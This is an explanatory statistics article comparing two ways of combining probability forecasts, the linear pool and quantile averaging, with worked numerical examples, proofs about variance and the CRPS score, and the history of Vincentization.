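# Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles when forecasts are combined

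## Two ways to average probability forecasts

A probability forecast gives the chance of every value that an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation or tomorrow's highest temperature, might take. When several people or models each make such a forecast, whoever has to act on them usually wants a single forecast, and the simplest way to get one is to average them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very near the true weight. It credits a 1969 article by Bates and Granger with popularising the practice among researchers. By 2021, nearly 14 per cent of published forecasting papers dealt with combination.

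For a long time forecasters mostly supplied single numbers, which can be averaged in only one obvious way, but probability distributions can be averaged in two. One can fix a temperature, say 21 degrees, and average the probabilities that the forecasters give to staying at or below it, which produces the linear pool. Or one can fix a probability, say 90 per cent, and average the temperatures that the forecasters are 90 per cent sure will not be exceeded, which produces the quantile average. The results often differ markedly, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor et al., 2021) illustrates with a pair of bell curves.

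### One forecast as a curve

Suppose Ana forecasts tomorrow's high in her town. She is sure it will be between 18 and 22 degrees Celsius and thinks every temperature in that range is equally likely. Her forecast is a predictive distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible values of an unknown quantity.

Two curves describe Ana's forecast. The density shows how concentrated the probability is around each value. Ana's is constant at 0.25 per degree between 18 and 22 degrees, and zero elsewhere. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. Ana's CDF is 0 up to 18 degrees, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 22. At 21 degrees it is 0.75, written F(21) = 0.75.

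The quantile at level u, written F⁻¹(u) because it inverts the CDF, is the value below which the quantity falls with probability u. Ana's 0.75 quantile is 21 degrees, and her 0.5 quantile, the median, is 20. The mean of a distribution is the average of its values weighted by their probabilities, which for Ana is also 20. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For a flat distribution it is the squared width divided by 12, so Ana's is 16/12, or about 1.33.

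Ben expects a warmer day but is less sure. His distribution is flat from 20 to 28 degrees, with a mean of 24 and a variance of 5.33. Someone has to combine the two forecasts.

### Vertical and horizontal averaging

With n forecasters whose CDFs are F₁ to Fₙ, the linear pool averages the CDFs at each value x:

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(x)$$

The quantile average does the same to the quantiles, at each level u:

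$$F^{-1}(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{-1}(u)$$

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the linear pool vertical averaging and the quantile average horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each averages the plotted CDFs. Ana's curve has height 0.75 at 21 degrees. Vertical averaging combines this height with the height of Ben's curve at the same temperature, (21 − 20)/8 = 0.125, so the linear pool at 21 degrees is (0.75 + 0.125)/2 = 0.4375. Horizontal averaging combines the temperatures at which the two curves reach the same height. Ben's curve reaches 0.75 at 26 degrees, so the quantile average at level 0.75 is (21 + 26)/2 = 23.5 degrees.

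Repeating this at other levels gives the rest of the two combined forecasts. The linear pool's column below takes a little more work, because one must average the CDFs and then invert the result.

| Level | Ana's quantile (°C) | Ben's quantile (°C) | Quantile average (°C) | Quantile of the linear pool (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| 0.25 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
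| 0.50 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| 0.75 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| 0.90 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 26.4 |

Both combined forecasts have a mean of 22 degrees, the average of Ana's mean and Ben's, but their medians differ. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that the median of the quantile average is always the average of the forecasters' medians, which is not generally true of the linear pool. The quantile average is also narrower, running from 19 to 25 degrees, while the linear pool runs from 18 to 28. In general, the variance of the quantile average never exceeds that of the linear pool.

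Drawing a temperature at random from each combined forecast shows how the two methods differ. For the linear pool, a fair coin toss decides whether the draw comes from Ana's distribution or Ben's, so every draw is a temperature that one of them might have drawn alone. For the quantile average, each draw is the midpoint between Ana's temperature and Ben's at the same quantile level, which is picked at random between 0 and 1.

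The linear pool's density at any temperature is the average of Ana's and Ben's densities: 0.125 per degree from 18 to 20, where only Ana's forecast has any probability; 0.1875 from 20 to 22, where the forecasts overlap; and 0.0625 from 22 to 28. The quantile average is flat, like both forecasts, with a density of 1/6 per degree. Taylor and Meng give a formula for this density. At each probability level, it is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals of the forecasters' densities, each taken at that forecaster's own quantile. Ana's reciprocal is 4 and Ben's is 8, so the average is 6 and the density is 1/6.

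Weights based on Ana's and Ben's past accuracy can replace 1/n in either formula. The linear pool's weights must be non-negative and sum to one to guarantee that the result is a CDF, whereas the quantile average needs only non-negative weights. Equal weights are still hard to beat in practice, largely because estimating better ones from limited data introduces errors.

### Distributions, single numbers and what forecasters report

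People who use a combined forecast often need only part of it. An electricity company planning for a hot day may want only the temperature that tomorrow's high has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, which is the quantile at level 0.95. A quantile is a functional, meaning a single number computed from a distribution. The mean and the expectile are also functionals. An expectile generalises the mean by allowing different weights for deviations above and below it. At level 0.5 it equals the mean, and at higher levels it moves towards the larger values.

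The company can average Ana's and Ben's distributions and compute its number from the result, or it can compute a number from each distribution and average the two. Both methods give the same mean, but their 0.95 quantiles differ by 2.5 degrees. The averaged distribution, called the linear pool, has a 0.95 quantile of 27.2, while the average of Ana's 21.8 and Ben's 27.6 is 24.7. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, treat the choice between combining distributions and combining functionals, such as means or quantiles, as the first step, before choosing weights. They observe that researchers more often combine distributions.

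Sometimes the combiner has little choice, because the forecasters have not reported whole distributions. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls economists, publishes combined forecasts of inflation and growth as histograms, with a probability for each of several ranges, or bins. Histograms suit the linear pool. If Ana and Ben report probabilities for bins two degrees wide, Ana puts 0.5 on 18–20 and 0.5 on 20–22, while Ben puts 0.25 on each of the four bins from 20 to 28. Averaging bin by bin gives the linear pool's probability for every bin, without any assumption about how probability is spread within a bin. The quantile average usually requires such an assumption, because a quantile will usually fall inside a bin.

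When forecasters report quantiles, averaging the quantiles is easy and the linear pool is harder to compute. Lists of quantiles at, say, the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 can be averaged level by level. But the linear pool at 21 degrees requires Ben's probability at 21 degrees, and if 21 is not among his reported quantiles, someone has to estimate the curve between the reported points, or beyond the outermost ones, where there is less information. A central 90 per cent prediction interval consists of the quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95, so averaging the lower ends and the upper ends of such intervals is quantile averaging at two levels. Wang and colleagues caution that the combined interval need not contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. If each forecaster reports only a single number, there is no distribution to pool.

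Quantile averaging can be unstable when a forecaster's CDF has a flat stretch, a case Taylor and Meng exclude by assumption. Suppose Cleo thinks a cold front is equally likely to arrive, giving a high of 10 to 12 degrees, or to miss the town, giving a high of 20 to 22. Her CDF rises to 0.5 at 12 degrees, stays flat until 20, and then rises again, so every temperature from 12 to 20 is a median. A common convention picks the lowest, 12. But if Cleo lowers her probability of the front from 50 to 49 per cent, her median jumps to just above 20 and the average of her median and Ana's rises by about four degrees, while the linear pool barely changes.

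### Judging a forecast of probabilities

A single outcome can't prove a probability forecast wrong unless the forecaster ruled that outcome out, but we can judge Ana's calibration over many days. If she is calibrated, her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so the high falls below her 0.1 quantile on about one day in ten and between her 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles on about half of all days. A common check is to evaluate each day's CDF at the temperature that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They pile up near both ends if she is overconfident, meaning that her distributions are too narrow and too many outcomes land in the tails. They bunch in the middle if she is underconfident, meaning that her distributions are too wide. Forecasts can also be miscalibrated in other ways, such as running three degrees too warm every day.

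A forecaster who issues the historical spread of June temperatures every morning in June will be close to calibrated but of little use. A better forecaster is also sharper, meaning that the predictive distribution is more concentrated, which one can measure without knowing the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, state the aim that most of the field accepts, which is to make the forecast as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness is valuable only if outcomes still occur about as often as the forecast probabilities imply.

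A score for comparing forecasters should reward both qualities at once. For a single quantile, the quantile score does this. If someone forecasts q for the quantile at level u and the outcome is y, the penalty is u(y − q) when the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − u)(q − y) when it is below. Lower is better. Suppose tomorrow's high is 25 degrees. At level 0.9, Ana forecast 21.6, which is 3.4 degrees too low, so her penalty is 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06. Ben forecast 27.2, which is 2.2 degrees too high, so his penalty is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22.

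With these unequal weights, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the quantile she believes in. Suppose she raises her 0.9 quantile by a tenth of a degree. Her penalty falls by 0.09 on days when the outcome is above it and rises by 0.01 on days when the outcome is below it. These changes cancel on average when outcomes fall below her forecast nine times as often as above it, as they should for a 0.9 quantile.

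For a whole distribution the most widely used penalty is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares the forecaster's CDF with the curve that a clairvoyant would have drawn, which is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

The symbol 1{x ≥ y} stands for the clairvoyant's curve. Suppose that the high is 21 degrees. Between 18 and 21, Ana's CDF rises from 0 to 0.75 while the clairvoyant's curve stays at 0, and integrating the squared gap gives 0.5625. Between 21 and 22, the clairvoyant's curve is at 1 and Ana's CDF rises from 0.75 to 1, which adds about 0.02. Her CRPS is therefore about 0.58 degrees. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one value has a CRPS equal to the distance between that value and the outcome, so a forecast of 20 degrees with certainty would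 score 1. The CRPS also equals twice the average of the quantile score over all levels between 0 and 1. When forecasters report only a list of quantiles, doubling the average score over the reported levels therefore approximates the CRPS.

Here are the CRPS values for Ana, Ben and both combined forecasts at three possible outcomes.

| Outcome (°C) | Ana | Ben | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
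| 21 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 22 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 27 | 6.33 | 1.79 | 4.00 | 3.54 |

The tie at 21 degrees is a coincidence. At 22, in the middle of both combined forecasts, the quantile average does better because it is narrower. At 27, which the quantile average excludes and the linear pool does not, the linear pool does better. In every row both combinations beat the average of Ana's and Ben's own scores. With equal weights, neither can do worse than that average, because the CRPS is a convex penalty, so the penalty for an averaged forecast is never larger than the average of the individual penalties. Which combination scores better overall depends on how often the outcomes are like 22 and how often they are like 27.

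### Origins of the two methods

The linear pool dates back at least to 1961, when M. Stone considered a group that must make a decision together and whose members agree on how good each result would be but disagree about the probabilities. He suggested taking a weighted average of their probabilities and choosing the decision that looks best under that average. The rule is democratic when the weights are equal. Gneiting and Ranjan describe the linear pool as the prevalent way of combining predictive distributions.

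The quantile average has its origins in a 1912 study by Stella Burnham Vincent of how white rats use their whiskers to find their way through a maze. One rat might learn the maze in ten trials and another in forty, so averaging all the rats' errors on trial twelve would mix animals that had finished learning with animals that had hardly begun. To compare the rats by stage of learning instead of trial number, Vincent divided each rat's trials into the same number of consecutive groups, such as ten, and averaged the errors within each group. She then averaged the first groups of all the rats together, then the second groups, and so on.

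Psychologists later used a similar method, which became known as Vincentization, to average response times. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent*, an article for general readers, attributes the formal description to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff and illustrates the method's appeal with error curves for five imaginary participants. All five curves rise equally steeply as the problems get harder, but at different levels of difficulty. Averaging them vertically gives a curve shallower than any participant's, while averaging them horizontally gives exactly the middle participant's curve. The article adds that the benefit may be largely illusory, because fitting psychological models to curves averaged this way gives no better estimates than more ordinary methods do.

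The name can also mislead, because it is used for two methods. *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape* (Sternberg, 2023) distinguishes quantile averaging from averaging bin means, which is often called "Vincentizing" and is closer to what Vincent did with the rats. Statisticians use the word for quantile averaging. *Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) studied it as a rule for combining probability distributions that keeps their common form when they differ only by a shift and a stretch.

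Psychologists averaging response times want to describe a typical participant, so a curve that resembles the individual curves serves them well. People combining forecasts want probabilities that are accurate when checked against outcomes, and for that purpose the linear pool had long been the default. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the linear pool with quantile averaging for combining expert opinions, using equal weights in both, and argued that quantile averaging was a viable alternative. Its title has since been the standard wording of the question. A decade later, results differed between applications, and Taylor and Meng still treated the choice as an empirical question.

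## Two normal forecasts: why averaging quantiles gives a sharper result

The difference between the two averages is easiest to see with normal distributions, or bell curves. The mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) fully determine a normal distribution. Howerton and colleagues illustrate the two methods with a pair of normal forecasts of new cases of a disease, made by forecasters whom we'll call Dan and Eve. Dan's forecast has a mean of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10. Eve expects more cases and is more certain, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

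| | Dan | Eve | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Median | 100 | 120 | 110 | 113.3 |
| Variance | 100 | 25 | 56.25 | 162.5 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Central 90% interval | 83.6 to 116.4 | 111.8 to 128.2 | 97.7 to 122.3 | 87.2 to 126.5 |

The linear pool has two peaks, one near 100 and a taller one near 120, with a trough at about 108, close to its mean. The quantile average is a single bell curve centred on 110. It gives a 50 per cent chance to a count between 105 and 115, compared with 20 per cent under the linear pool.

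### Why the means agree

If someone picks a level U at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and reads off the quantile F⁻¹(U), the result is a random draw from F. The mean of a distribution is therefore the average of its quantiles over all levels. Write μᵢ for the mean of forecaster i. For the quantile average,

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{-1}(u)\,du=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^1 F_i^{-1}(u)\,du=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i$$

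A draw from the linear pool comes from each forecaster's distribution with probability 1/n, so the pool's mean is also the average of the μᵢ. Here both combined forecasts have a mean of 110.

Taylor and Meng extend the equal-mean result to unequal weights, provided both methods use the same weights. Some other ways of combining distributions don't have this property, including taking the median of the forecasters' CDFs and using the logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the densities. Because the two averages share a mean, any difference in their accuracy must come from something else, such as their spread.

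### The variance of the linear pool

Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Forecaster i's distribution has a mean square of σᵢ² + μᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation. The pool's mean square is the average of these, so with μ̄ for the average of the means,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pool}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the average variance, and the second is the disagreement, the variance of the forecasters' means around their average. Dan's and Eve's variances average 62.5. Their means each lie 10 cases from the average of 110, so the disagreement is 100 and the pool's variance is 162.5. Most of that variance comes from the distance between the two means, and would remain even if Dan and Eve were both certain of their numbers.

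### Why the quantile average has the smaller variance

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* established this result. One way to prove it is to produce both combined forecasts from the same random draw.

Suppose we draw a level U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and, independently, a forecaster J, each with probability 1/n. Let X be forecaster J's quantile at level U. Then X is a draw from the linear pool. If we hold U fixed and average X over the choice of forecaster, we get the average of all the forecasters' quantiles at level U, which is a draw from the quantile average. So quantile averaging removes the variation in the linear pool that comes from the choice of forecaster.

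A standard identity, the law of total variance, divides the variance of X into the variance of these averages and the variance that remains around them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X\mid U]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid U)\bigr]$$

The left side is the pool's variance. The first term on the right is the quantile average's variance. The second is the variance across forecasters of their quantiles at each level, averaged over all levels. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the forecasts are the same.

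At the 0.1 level, Dan's quantile is 87.2 and Eve's is 113.6. Each is 13.2 from their average, so the variance at that level is about 174. The variance is 100 at the median and about 46 at the 0.9 level, where the quantiles are 112.8 and 126.4. At any one level, both quantiles are the same number of standard deviations, z, from their means, so they are 100 + 10z and 120 + 5z and differ by 20 − 5z. Two equally likely numbers have a variance equal to the square of half their difference, here (10 − 2.5z)². Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this variance over all levels is 100 + 6.25 = 106.25. Subtracting it from 162.5, the variance of the averaged distribution, leaves 56.25 as the variance of the forecast that averages quantiles, so its standard deviation is 7.5.

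The 100 again comes from the disagreement between the two means. The 6.25 is the variance of the two standard deviations, 10 and 5, around their average of 7.5. Both terms add to the variance of the pool but not to that of the quantile average. With a weight w on Dan and 1 − w on Eve, the gap between the two variances is 425 × w(1 − w), which is largest at equal weights.

The same argument applies to more than variance. Replacing X by its average at each level can never raise the expected value of a convex function, one whose graph bends upwards. Even powers, such as squares and fourth powers, are convex, so *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* can list the result for every even moment, the mean of an even power of the quantity.

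Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, puts a third quantity, the average variance, between the other two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pool}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2\;\ge\;\mathrm{Var}_{\text{quantile average}}$$

For Dan and Eve, the inequalities are 162.5 ≥ 62.5 ≥ 56.25. The first is an equality when the means are equal. The second is an equality only when the forecasts differ by nothing more than a shift, so equal variances are not enough. Cooke gives the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and its tenth power, both rescaled to have variance 1. Averaging their quantiles gives a variance of 0.83.

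Cooke also points out that the quantile average's variance does not depend on the means. Suppose Eve had forecast 200 cases, with the same standard deviation of 5. The pool's standard deviation would rise from 12.7 to about 51, while the quantile average's would stay at 7.5. The quantile average would be centered on 150, a count that both Dan and Eve consider practically impossible.

### Standard deviations average, variances do not

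That the quantile average of two normal forecasts is itself normal follows from a general property. In a location-scale family, whose members differ only by a shift and a stretch, one can write every quantile as

$$F_i^{-1}(u)=\mu_i+\sigma_i L^{-1}(u)$$

where L is the CDF of the family's standard member. For normal distributions that is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging over forecasters gives μ̄ + σ̄L⁻¹(u), where σ̄ is the average of the standard deviations. The result belongs to the same family, and its location and scale are the averages of the forecasters' locations and scales. Averaging Dan's 10 and Eve's 5 gives 7.5.

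When forecasts come from one location-scale family, the standard deviation of their quantile average is the weighted average of the forecasters' standard deviations. It is easy to average the variances instead by mistake. Howerton and colleagues' summary of the two methods does this, and its formula is correct only when all the standard deviations are equal. For Dan and Eve, the formula would give a variance of 62.5, a standard deviation of 7.9, but the paper's own plotted example has the correct value, 7.5. Outside a location-scale family, the quantile average's standard deviation can be smaller than the average standard deviation but never larger.

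*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) uses the same rule for forecasts from neural networks, with weights and with a constant added to the location. The rule takes very little computation, since two averages replace a calculation at every quantile level. The linear pool has no such shortcut, because a mixture of normal distributions is not normal unless the components coincide.

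Thomas and Ross proved in 1980 that location-scale families are the only families of distributions in which averaging the quantiles of members always gives another member. Conversely, Genest proved that among rules that apply the same formula at every level to the forecasters' quantiles at that level, only quantile averaging preserves the shape of every location-scale family.

Quantile averaging keeps the normal shape, and whether this is an advantage depends on why the forecasts were normal. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* argues that if outcomes really are normal, the combined forecast should be too. But a modeller may have chosen the normal shape only for convenience, hoping that a mixture of models would make up for it. Quantile averaging would then still give a normal forecast, whereas a linear pool of normal forecasts can have two peaks, a long tail on one side,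 or both.

### The density and the tails

Where a CDF rises steeply, neighbouring quantiles lie close together. Formally, the slope of the quantile function at level u is one divided by the density at that quantile. Differentiating the definition of the quantile average, and writing Q(u) for its quantile at level u and f for its density, therefore gives

$$\frac{1}{f(Q(u))}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{f_i\bigl(F_i^{-1}(u)\bigr)}$$

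This formula gave the density of 1/6 for Ana's and Ben's forecasts, and it makes the quantile average's density a harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities. Taylor and Meng credit it to a 2016 commentary on sea-level forecasts by Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke. At the median, Dan's density is 0.0399 per case and Eve's is 0.0798. Their harmonic mean is 0.0532, which is the peak height of a normal curve with standard deviation 7.5.

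The harmonic mean of several numbers lies close to the smallest of them. Cooke gives the example of densities of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of about 0.02. Because of this property, the quantile average has a low density far out in the tails compared with the least certain forecaster's distribution.

Dan, whose forecast has the thicker tails, puts the chance of fewer than 70 cases at about 1 in 740, and Eve puts it at practically zero. The linear pool averages the two chances, which gives about 1 in 1,500. Under the quantile average, 70 is more than five standard deviations below the mean, so the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

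*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* proves a general version for two forecasters, one of whom has a thicker tail. Far enough out, the linear pool's density stays proportional to the thicker-tailed forecaster's. The quantile average's density becomes negligible next to it, at least when the thicker-tailed distribution has a concave log density, as the normal does. One cautious forecaster therefore has much less influence on the quantile average's tails than on the pool's, which matters to anyone combining forecasts to guard against extreme events. The paper's remedy is to let the weights vary by quantile level.

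### What "always sharper" covers

The abstract of *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* describes the quantile average as "always sharper", meaning that it has lower variance. This is correct for variance, but it doesn't mean that every interval is narrower.

Suppose two normal forecasts both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The quantile average has a standard deviation of 5.5 and a variance of 30.25, against a variance of 50.5 for the linear pool. But the pool has the narrower central 50 per cent interval, which runs from −1.5 to 1.5, while that of the quantile average runs from −3.7 to 3.7. This is because half of the pool's draws come from the forecast with a standard deviation of 1 and lie close to 0. The other half come from the wider forecast and give the pool its long tails. The two central intervals are equally wide at a coverage of about 73 per cent,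 and above that the pool's are wider. At 90 per cent, the pool's interval is about ±12.8, against ±9.0 for the quantile average.

For Dan and Eve's forecasts, the pool's central 50 and 90 per cent intervals contain those of the quantile average, but the central 10 per cent intervals do not overlap. The quantile average's interval runs from 109.1 to 110.9, and the pool's runs from just above 110.9 to about 115.1. The pool's interval is still wider, but it lies higher because the pool's median is 113.3.

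Taylor and Meng, following Lichtendahl and colleagues, set out the conditions for the intervals to be nested at every level. The forecasts must come from one location-scale family with a symmetric, single-peaked shape. They must also have the same scale, and their means must lie symmetrically around the overall mean, which is always true of two forecasts. Then any interval from a level below 0.5 to a level above 0.5 under the linear pool contains the quantile average's interval, and so is at least as wide.

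The proof for two forecasters is short. Measure everything from the midpoint of the two means, let t be half the distance between them, and let F₀ be the CDF that both forecasts would share if they were centred on the midpoint. At a point z, the pool's CDF is

$$\tfrac12 F_0(z+t)+\tfrac12 F_0(z-t)$$

When t is 0, the pool's CDF is that of the quantile average. As t grows, the pool's CDF at z changes in proportion to the density at z + t minus the density at z − t. If z is below the midpoint, z + t is closer to the centre than z − t, so this difference is never negative and the CDF never falls. The pool therefore has more probability than the quantile average below every such point, so its lower quantiles are further out and, by symmetry, so are its upper quantiles. If Dan and Eve both had a standard deviation of 7.5, the pool's 50 per cent interval would be 99.9 to 120.1, and the quantile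 average's would be 104.9 to 115.1.

### Scoring against the average forecaster

Whether less variance brings forecasts closer to the outcomes depends on how well calibrated the forecasters are and what they know. But neither average ever has a worse CRPS than the average forecaster, and an equivalent formula for the CRPS shows why:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

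Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second reduces the penalty, and reduces it more when the draws are farther apart on average.

For the linear pool, the first term is the average of the forecasters' first terms, since every draw from the pool is a draw from one of them. The improvement comes entirely from the second term, because two draws from the pool may come from different forecasters, and then they tend to lie further apart. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the pool's CRPS equals the forecasters' average CRPS minus an amount that measures how much their whole distributions differ and doesn't depend on the outcome. The same holds for kernel scores in general, a family that includes the CRPS and the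 squared error of the mean. For Dan and Eve, this amount is 2.97 cases.

With the quantile average, the two terms swap roles. Taylor and Meng's proof uses the fact that every forecaster's quantiles increase with the level. The difference between the quantiles at two levels therefore has the same sign for all forecasters, so the distance between the averaged quantiles equals the average of the forecasters' distances. This makes the second term the average of the forecasters' second terms. The first term is never worse than the average of their first terms, because the distance from an average to the outcome is at most the average distance. It is strictly better at a given level only if the forecasters' quantiles there fall on opposite sides of the outcome, so that their errors partly cancel.

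| Outcome (cases) | Average of Dan's and Eve's CRPS | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.76 | 6.79 | 6.40 |
| 110 | 6.64 | 3.68 | 1.75 |
| 120 | 7.85 | 4.88 | 6.40 |
| 130 | 15.81 | 12.85 | 15.79 |

The linear pool improves on the average of Dan's and Eve's scores by the same amount in every row. The quantile average improves on it by nearly 5 when the outcome falls between the two forecasts, but by only 0.02 when the outcome is 130, which is above Dan's and Eve's quantiles at most levels.

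The second term also measures spread. If a forecast is right, its expected CRPS is half the mean distance between two draws from it, which is 5.64 for Dan and 2.82 for Eve. For the quantile average it is the mean of these two values, 4.23, and for the pool it is 4.23 + 2.97 = 7.20. By this measure, as by variance, the quantile average is never more spread out than the pool. Krüger notes that one can construct other kernel scores that reverse the order, though such cases are untypical in practice.

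A guarantee has to be proved separately for each scoring rule. Taylor and Meng report a proof by Lichtendahl and colleagues that the linear pool scores no worse than the average forecaster under four rules. These are the CRPS, the linear score (minus the density at the outcome), the log score (minus the logarithm of that density) and the quadratic score (the integral of the squared density, minus twice the density at the outcome). All four are convex in the probabilities that the pool averages.

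Taylor and Meng credit the same article with a guarantee for the quantile average under the linear and log scores, and under the quadratic score when certain conditions hold. They add a guarantee under the CRPS themselves. But if the linear and log scores are penalties on the density at the outcome, those two guarantees must also need conditions, because Dan and Eve's forecasts are counterexamples. If the outcome is 120 cases, their densities average 0.043 and the quantile average's density is 0.022, so its linear score is worse. If the outcome is 130 cases, its log score is 6.49, which is worse than their average of 6.12. The log-score guarantee does hold for normal forecasts with equal standard deviations, since the score then depends only on the squared distance between the mean and the outcome.

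The CRPS guarantee needs no such conditions and holds for any set of weights, so neither combination can score worse than the worst forecaster. The CRPS is also convex in the weights under both methods, so a search for the best weights on past data has found them once small changes no longer improve the score.

### Two ways of measuring the distance between forecasts

The average of several numbers is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Mathematicians extend this idea to other objects, such as distributions, by choosing a distance and finding the object that minimises the same sum, which they call a barycentre. Averaging distributions and averaging quantiles both give barycentres, but under different distances.

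The distance that belongs to the CRPS compares two CDFs by height:

$$d(F,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

At each value x, the average of the forecasters' heights has the smallest sum of squared differences from them, so the barycentre is the linear pool. Krüger proves this for every kernel score when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and regards it as an argument for using the pool when the combination should represent a consensus.

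The Wasserstein distance asks how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Imagine each distribution as a heap of sand, and choose the way of shifting the sand that makes the average squared distance as small as possible. On a line, the best plan keeps the grains in order, so that each quantile of one distribution goes to the same quantile of the other. The squared distance becomes

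$$W^2(F,G)=\int_0^1\bigl(F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\bigr)^2\,du$$

Now the average at each level gives the smallest sum, so the barycentre is the quantile average (Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos, 2026, *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions*).

For two normal distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Between Dan and Eve it is 400 + 25 = 425. The quantile average lies halfway between them, at a squared distance of 425/4 = 106.25 from each. The linear pool's variance exceeds the quantile average's by the same amount, because both numbers equal the variance between the two forecasters' quantiles at each level, averaged over all levels. Under the CRPS distance, the linear pool is on average 2.97 from Dan's and Eve's forecasts, and its score is better than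 their average score by this same amount whatever the outcome. The quantile average is farther from them, at 3.65 on average.

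## Two forecasters with different information: when each average is too wide or too narrow

The quantile average never has a larger variance than the linear pool. A smaller variance helps only if the pool is too wide, which depends on how well the forecasters judge their own uncertainty and how much their information overlaps. An invented example with two forecasters is simple enough to solve exactly.

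Suppose a firm's sales next month will differ from their usual level, in millions of euros, by

$$Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$$

Here X₁ is the change in home orders, X₂ is the change in export orders, and ε covers everything that can't be known in advance. The three are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Fay sees only X₁ and Gus sees only X₂. Each reports a normal forecast whose mean is the number they saw and whose variance is s². Fay's error is X₂ + ε and Gus's is X₁ + ε, so both errors have variance 2. Both forecasters are therefore calibrated if s² is 2 and overconfident if it is smaller.

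Both ways of averaging give the mean (X₁ + X₂)/2, which misses the outcome by

$$Y-\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)=\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)+\varepsilon$$

This error has variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is less than 2 because Fay's and Gus's errors partly cancel. A combined forecast of the right width therefore has variance 1.5. The quantile average has variance s². The linear pool's variance is larger by (X₁ − X₂)²/4, which measures the forecasters' disagreement and averages 0.5 over many months.

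### Four levels of confidence

The table gives the results for four values of s². Coverage is the share of months in which a central 90 per cent interval contains the outcome.

| s² | Coverage, Fay or Gus alone | Variance, quantile average | Average variance, linear pool | Coverage, quantile average | Coverage, linear pool | CRPS, quantile average | CRPS, linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
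| 2 | 90% | 2 | 2.5 | 94% | 96% | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 1.5 | 2 | 90% | 93% | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| 1 | 76% | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 88% | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.5 | 1 | 66% | 77% | 0.729 | 0.717 |

When s² is 2, Fay and Gus are right about their own uncertainty and both combined forecasts are too wide, the linear pool by twice as much as the quantile average. When s² is 1.5, Fay and Gus are slightly overconfident, and the quantile average has exactly the right variance. When s² is 1, the linear pool has the right variance on average. When s² is 0.5, both combinations are too narrow, but the linear pool is closer to the right variance.

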